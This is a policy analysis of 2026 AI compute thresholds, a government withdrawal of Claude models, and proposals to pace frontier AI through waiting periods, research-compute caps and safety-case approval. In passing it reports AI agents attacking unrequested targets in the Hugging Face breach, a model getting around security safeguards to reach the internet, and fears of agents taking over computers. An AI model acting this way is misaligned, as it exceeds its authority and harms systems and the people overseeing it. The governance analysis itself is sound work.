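Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face breach outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). California requires companies to report incidents involving models above the threshold, so a company that must publish a safety framework because of its largest model could still leave an accident with a smaller one unreported.

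Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish, who works at Anthropic, thinks the company trains its models more efficiently than most and would therefore be affected more by the change. If he is right, Anthropic is asking for a rule that would inconvenience it, though the lower threshold would also cover smaller competitors.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, raised that objection a few days before the disclosure. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would impose costs on small developers and that leading models used about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much. His figure for leading models is clearly too high for most of the Claude models of 2026. But his worry about small developers is reasonable, because at the same rental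 price a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost only about $14 million. New York's revenue test partly addresses this worry by sparing small companies the heaviest duties. They would still have to report incidents, which seems fair to ask of anyone with a capable model.

### A first filter that needs upkeep

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter, not as a measure of risk. They think it is the best tool available for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely, and that tests of what a model can do should supplement it. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, objects that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She thinks thresholds fixed in law will probably fail to reduce risk.

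These positions are closer than they sound, because Heim and Koessler also reject a permanently fixed number. A first filter has to let very few dangerous models through, since a model it misses is never examined more closely. By their reasoning, the 10²⁶ threshold is now too high. Kaplan's disclosure is a strong argument for lowering the threshold and adding a second test based on capability, but a weaker one for abandoning compute thresholds.

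Laws usually include an updating clause to keep compute thresholds from going out of date. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, and it can place a model below the threshold under the same duties if the model seems capable enough. In California, a state department has to advise every year on whether the definitions need changing, but the legislature would have to make the change. The European clause allows faster updates, but it also gives companies someone to lobby, and a threshold written into a statute is more stable.

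A law could instead lower the threshold by formula each year, which would make the updating automatic as well. The formula would be hard to choose because officials can only estimate efficiency, as with the output gap in the Taylor rule, and the companies have the best data. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the threshold after three years would need to be eight times lower than if it rises threefold. By the third year, the sixfold formula would also cover training runs that cost well under a million dollars, producing more reports than a regulator could usefully read. Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute", which adjusts the compute count for better methods, highly promising, but it would require the same efficiency estimate.

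### The withdrawal order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to "covered frontier models" before releasing them. The order said it created no licensing requirement, as Al Habtoor Research Centre notes. According to Just Security, a legal journal, the administration would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new act of Congress to create one lawfully.

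Ten days later the Commerce Department used its existing export powers to bar foreigners from using Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the publicly available version of the same model, and Anthropic withdrew both. Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". The models returned on 1 July. In the meantime, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to organizations the government had vetted. According to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, OpenAI said it was doing this under pressure from the administration and did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

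Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the action against Fable to security fears. The models had not failed any published government standard, so outsiders could not tell whether those fears were justified, and some doubted that they were the real reason. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", and a commentator there suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of Claude. Little direct evidence supports that suspicion, but a government that acts without stated criteria has trouble refuting it.

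The administration reportedly finished the framework for its order in early August but declined to publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The framework was still secret in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, lists the questions this left unanswered, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a company may still share its models with foreign governments. A company can't prepare for a trigger without knowing what it is. Some people in the industry had already begun to miss the Biden administration's approach, even though many had welcomed Trump's promise to leave them alone, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond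 to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

### Whether a trigger agreed beforehand would have helped

A compute threshold would probably have slowed the decision, mainly by starting it earlier. A threshold of 10²⁵ would almost certainly have covered both models, and Anthropic would have known this before it began training them. Officials could then have examined the models before the public had access. Under the June order, a 30-day review that began on the day Trump signed it would have ended on 2 July, one day after the models became available again. A review before release would have kept the models unavailable for perhaps ten days longer than the ban did, but nobody would have lost a product they were already using.

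The officials would have needed a capability trigger to tell whether the models were dangerous. Anthropic proposed one in a draft federal bill that leaked in October. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). New York's definition of a catastrophic risk uses the same figures. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" because they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic agreed to revise it.

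The advocates had a point, since Anthropic itself had spent nine months unable to establish whether one of its models posed a high weapons risk. A government that had to prove such a risk before acting would often act too late or not at all. But if officials could block any model whose danger they couldn't rule out, they would block many harmless ones. The amount of evidence needed to activate the trigger matters at least as much as the number of deaths in its definition, and would be difficult to agree on beforehand.

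The government's action also had some merit. It acted within days, on a danger that may have been real, when no compute threshold in American law would have stopped the models. It reversed itself in less than three weeks, so if this was a false alarm, it did much less damage than closing a sound bank would. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, though not in this way.

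A prior agreement could most clearly have improved the process for lifting the order. Traders know from the start when a trading halt will end, but on 12 June nobody outside the government and perhaps Anthropic knew what would bring the models back, or when. The government could have set an expiry date and a duty to give reasons for any extension, even without agreement on how to measure danger. Those terms would not have improved the first decision, but they would have obliged officials to review it after the initial alarm had passed. The day after the order, Hendrix (2026) called in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* for a regulatory system with "a more stable equilibrium". After further incidents that summer, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, asked for well-defined government powers to respond, in place before the next major incident.

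## Waiting periods and limits on research computing: the pacing proposals of 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Pacing means deliberately delaying when companies develop AI of a given capability. Legal compute thresholds are based on the number of operations that go into one model, but pacing would also have to slow the experiments and software improvements that make the next model better.

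### From the letter to Anthropic's delay

Dario Amodei took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over computers across the whole internet.

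He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 he believed that spending an extra year or two on making models reliably do what their developers intend could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second would need government support because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

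Also in September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He wanted the government to be able to block releases and internal training, under a defined procedure that would prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had reason to ask for such a procedure, because it had lost two models to an unexplained order in June. Later that day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human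 intelligence, which would be revised over time.

### A six-week delay and a 14-day rule

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The decision applied only to that model, and no published trigger required it, since Anthropic had in February dropped its general promise to pause. The company had decided that it needed better alignment and better security for the model's weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

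A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) doubted that the delay was real, wondering whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the public announcement were a cover for racing ahead, an insider would probably reveal it. Other changes made at the same time are harder to explain as normal scheduling. More than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior, were moving from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards. Anthropic had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its classifiers against misuse improved, though this restricts customers rather than research.

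The second announcement was a standing rule, which Amodei called an experiment. Constantin reported that each time Anthropic finishes a model that advances the frontier, its researchers will wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable. This is much closer to an automatic commitment, because the end of training triggers the wait and its length is fixed. During those two weeks, nobody has to decide whether the new model is safe enough to help build its successor, and testers can work without holding up a manager who wants to start that day. But the rule requires nothing after the 14 days, so if the tests are still unclear, the company will have to decide then, with all the usual reasons to hurry.

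Anthropic judges which models advance the frontier, and it can end the experiment at any time. For now it has little reason to interpret the trigger narrowly, because a false alarm only means doing research with a slightly weaker model for two weeks. That could change if the wait grew longer, as Amodei said it might.

### Three designs

Amodei's proposed law would extend the waiting period to the whole industry and set it at perhaps 60 to 90 days, with a government agency able to lengthen it substantially. He wanted to limit recursive self-improvement without defining exactly where it begins. AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing data-filtering code. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. A waiting period allows both kinds of work but makes companies do them with older models.

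A cap on research computing limits how much of its compute a company may use to make models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research and 19 percent on serving customers. Under one possible cap, the research share would fall to about 19 percent and the customer share would rise to 51 percent. The company would keep its chips and could earn money from them, which makes a cap easier to accept than a shutdown.

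The third design is approval based on a safety case, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If the auditors are not convinced, work stops until the company answers their objections. Amodei's principle for pacing the frontier as a whole is of this general kind. He would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

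Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls pacing unconditional if the same restriction applies all the time, and conditional if the restriction depends on something such as a risk assessment or a capability threshold. A permanent cap of 10 percent is unconditional. Approval based on a safety case is conditional, so it might slow one company but not its rival, or slow the same company one week but not the next. A waiting period has a trigger, but it will work almost like a permanent restriction if companies keep finishing better models every few weeks. Lifland also describes a middle option, in which officials can adjust the restriction without conditions fixed beforehand. The agency that could lengthen Amodei's waiting period would have this discretion.

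An unconditional rule has no trigger that anyone could misread or argue over, but it slows research even when there is no danger. An if-then commitment is supposed to impose almost no burden until a model reaches the tripwire.

### How much time each would buy

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development and has written many of the detailed pacing proposals. The group simulates "takeoff", the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. Milestones in this period include an AI that fully automates AI research and, later, one that can do nearly all white-collar work. The table combines estimates from Larsen and Dean, from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), and from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

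| Measure | Main assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | In force throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks for automated AI research, 4 weeks for white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Starts January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months for automated AI research, 3.5–5 months for white-collar work |
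| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Research continues with older models | 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Research continues with older models | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 15 percent cap on research compute | Starts January 2027 | About a year for the "intelligence explosion", very rapid self-improvement |

These figures are much less certain than they look. Lifland's are medians of wide ranges, and Larsen and Dean call theirs a rough estimate. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's. Lifland also assumes that the wait would cover every small improvement, which he calls generous. If it covered only major new models, companies could keep upgrading their research tools in small steps, which would shorten the delay.

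A six-week delay gains only two or three days, while a two-week wait gains a month, because the six-week delay happens once and research continues during it. The model that starts training in January can use whatever the company has learned since November. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect. Even so, the main benefit of the delay is probably giving Anthropic time to secure its weights, which the simulation does not measure.

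A waiting period starts again with each new model. Suppose that every model doubles the speed of research, and that the next four generations would take 160, 80, 40 and 20 days, or 300 days in total, if researchers could always use the newest model. With a 14-day wait, they work at half speed for the first 14 days of each generation, which adds 7 days each time and 28 in total. A 60-day wait adds 30 days to each of the first three generations. It adds only 20 to the fourth, because researchers finish that generation in 40 days with the older model, before the wait ends. The total delay is 110 days.

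In this invented example, as in Gould and Bostock's simulation, making the wait more than four times as long increases the delay less than fourfold. Any waiting period has a limited effect because the older model is never far behind. Gould and Bostock point out that neither version comes close to the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September.

A cap works on research speed directly, but cutting compute by three-quarters does not cut speed by three-quarters. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that speed rises with the square root of research compute. If a company went from 64 to 15 percent, its research would run at √(15/64), or a little under half, of its former speed. Gan's full model also lets total compute double every six months and lets better models speed up research. If a company puts a share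 x of its compute into capabilities research, starting from a normal 50 percent, takeoff lasts

T = 12 log₂(1 + 1.83 / √(x / 0.5)) months.

This gives 18 months at a 50 percent share, about 22 at 25 percent, and 25.4 at 15 percent. The 15 percent share means a delay of just over 7 months. That is shorter than the year that Larsen and Dean calculated, although the two calculations start from different shares and measure different periods. By either calculation, a strict cap would add more time than the waiting periods under discussion.

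Nobody is sure how much compute matters to research. METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments. Allowing for this brings AI's share below half and makes a limit on research compute look more effective.

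elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

### Stored-up progress and hidden computing

If a government delays only training runs, companies can continue to improve their methods. Unused improvements then pile up and produce a sudden jump when the next run starts, which Lifland calls a software overhang. A foreign government could also steal the improvements in the meantime. A cap on research compute reduces the overhang because it also slows experiments.

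A cap on research computing depends on accurate records of how each company uses its computing. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every computing job, classify it as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. They count a job as capabilities research if it makes models more capable in any way, even if it also makes them safer. They admit that they can't define this category crisply and that many cases are borderline.

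A researcher who has used up the quota therefore has a reason to call the next experiment safety work. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that each disclosure, perhaps every two weeks, should describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company did not count as capabilities research. They worry most about misclassified work and unrecorded computing, since both can happen without anyone planning to deceive. They want companies to put the disclosures first in the safety frameworks that California requires, and later in channels with heavier penalties for false statements.

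Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they believe stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company under a 15 percent cap could actually be using 21 percent. Under Gan's square-root assumption, its research would then go about 18 percent faster than the cap is meant to allow, which would weaken the cap but not defeat it.

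Existing accounts of compute use fall far short of this standard. Gan cites the registration statement for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company says it plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of research compute went to safety came from best-effort labels covering a single week.

The AI Futures Project's August proposal offers a way around the problem of definition. A company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, and publish all the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. The auditor would then check whether the company had published its work instead of judging what the work was for. A company that used the safety share for capabilities research would give its discoveries to competitors. But some of those competitors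 may be the rivals the government most wants to keep behind.

A waiting period needs much the same inspection, because a company could run the new model on chips the auditor doesn't know about. It might also sell the model to customers during the wait and bring their research back into the company, or use a competitor's newest model for its own research. The wait would probably also have to cover outside customers' use of a model for AI research, which is much harder to monitor.

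### Committing before the safety research is known

Fixing compute shares in advance would be brittle if the best shares depended on something nobody knows yet, such as how much safety research will achieve. Gan tests this with a model in which a regulator decides how one company divides its compute. At full speed, the company devotes 50 percent to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The regulator wants to minimize the probability that people permanently lose control of AI. It may not delay any level of capability by more than 12 months, because a rival could overtake the company. It also may not reduce customers' services beyond a set limit, which in the main case is 11.5 percent of what they would have received during takeoff.

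If F is capability and S is the stock of safety knowledge, the danger at each moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] e⁻ˢ.

The first term, h, is the danger of having a model of a given capability around for another month, and the second is the danger of each increase in capability. Slowing down adds months of exposure, which raises the first term's total. It also gives safety knowledge, S, more time to accumulate, and each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the danger from then on. So slowing down helps only if researchers learn enough in the extra time, as Amodei also says.

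Gan considers 13 possibilities for how safety research might work. They differ in how productive the research is, whether its results still apply to stronger models, whether more compute helps, and whether the danger continues after takeoff. The regulator has to choose one fixed set of shares before learning which possibility is true. It picks the set that, in the worst case, falls least short of the best choice it could have made had it known.

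In ten of the 13 possibilities, safety research does not also make AI more capable. In those ten, committing without knowing which possibility is true raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points in the main case. The regulator's ignorance matters little because it concerns how much protection the shares will provide. It hardly affects which shares are best and does not affect what must be given up for them.

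The commitment can lose 5.9 points when safety research also advances capabilities, if customers can use the freed compute as soon as takeoff ends. Capabilities then arrive sooner and customers lose less, so a regulator who knew this could have required more safety research. A regulator would therefore most need to understand the line between safety and capabilities work before fixing the shares, and auditors would struggle to draw that line.

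This result is encouraging for people who want to commit early, but it is narrow. Gan compares fixed shares only with other fixed shares and assumes the rival never responds. The danger levels come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. When the safety technology is known, the best fixed shares lower that probability to 58 percent if customers can use the freed compute immediately. Spending more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51 percent. If danger continues after takeoff, the shares chosen without knowing the safety technology leave the probability above 99 percent. A commitment can therefore be nearly as good as an informed choice and still leave people in great danger.

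### Whether to slow down before the danger line

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project said their best guess at the ideal system was approval based on risk, with outside assessors enforcing a maximum level. A company could then go faster by choosing a safer method, even one that used computing power less efficiently, whereas it gains nothing from that choice under a plain cap. They also thought this system would need the most preparation and would be the easiest for a malicious or incompetent government to abuse.

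According to elifland and romeo, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic likewise prefers blocking a company's internal use of a model, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments, to moving compute away from research. Blocking internal use would restrict the particular model that seems dangerous and let other research continue. It would also cover the use of AI to speed up AI development, which a rule about public releases would miss.

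In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) compares this approach to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should slow down earlier, because the brakes may work less well than expected. Westover argues that even with a perfect alarm for models whose release would cause direct harm, stopping only when it sounded would be a mistake. A company close to building a dangerous model already has the methods for building one, and a thief could take them. A sudden halt would also leave governments little time to negotiate.

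No such device exists. Westover says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to judge without firm principles while companies pressed them to approve, and the companies would probably carry on as before, but with official approval. Companies might also avoid realistic tests for fear of what the models would do. Anthropic's trouble in applying its own thresholds supports much of this.

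Westover would start with cruder rules, such as banning the use of any model less than six months old for AI research, or limiting research compute to 10 percent of its level at the end of 2026, or even to zero. These rules also depend on a judgment about danger, and he thinks the Hugging Face breach and recent security failures already show that full speed is unsafe. But a government would have to make that judgment only once, before any particular launch depended on it, while auditors of safety cases would have to make it again for each new model.

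The main drawback of his approach is that a restriction that is always on doesn't loosen automatically when the risk falls. If researchers found a reliable way to control strong models, a company under a fixed cap would still have to go slowly until officials changed the cap. Westover regards his measures as a stopgap until scientists develop better ways to assess risk. That seems right, though a stopgap without an end date or a scheduled review could easily stay in force for years.

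Lifland goes further and would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is a trigger of sorts, but only the company can tell whether it has been met.

### Foreign rivals

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China did not slow down at all, the longest proposed waiting period would use up much of that lead, and a cap that delayed American companies by a year would eliminate it.

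China would probably slow down somewhat if American companies did. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American models and might steal American methods, so they would have less to copy. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a lead of a few months matters less than America's advantage of about nine to one in AI compute. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so it could catch up if it fell behind.

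That argument depends on the United States keeping its advantage and being free to use it. Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs apart, or if export controls failed. Relying on compute is also in some tension with capping it. A government could lift a cap in an emergency, but it would have to notice in time that a rival was about to pull ahead, and rivals hide their progress. The trigger for an escape clause tied to Chinese progress would therefore be at least as hard to assess as the capability thresholds.

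Lifland thinks the deeper problem is that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any lead could cover. If so, domestic pacing would mainly help the United States gain time to reach an international agreement and persuade China that it is serious. A restriction already in force is better evidence of seriousness than a promise to stop later, as Westover also argues.

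### What politicians might do in a hurry

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI at some point, whether or not anyone has worked out how. He thinks politicians frightened by the speed of progress will ask for a clever method. If nobody has one, he expects them to shut down one or two laboratories, ban new models, or tell chief executives that recursive self-improvement is now illegal. The unexplained withdrawal of two Claude models in June makes this plausible.

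On this view, preparing a pacing rule would relieve pressure on legislators as well as on companies. Leicht would prepare three measures to use in sequence: limits on resources, safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress they may make in a given time. He notes that limits on compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but thinks companies could game them fairly easily. He argues that industry might even gain from pacing, because a government that feels it is losing control is more likely to take over the technology.

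According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI by 4 December 2026. None had become law. Under each bill, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up tests for advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, which Amodei had also asked for. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) strongly agreed with him.

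| Bill | Main sponsor | How it would restrain companies |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Tests and power to block, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Government approval before any advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for harm to others; power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

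Schiff's bill resembles a system of approval based on a safety case, so it would face Westover's objections about weak evidence and pressure on whoever gives the approval. A rule about release would also do little to slow a company that used its newest model only for its own research. Lifland does not expect any law to avoid disputed judgments about which models to block, but he would rather have the government make those judgments than leave them to companies assessing the risks of their own products.

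Of the three, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing, because it would let the government directly limit the growth of capabilities. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028, and by then the whole takeoff in Gan's scenario could be over.
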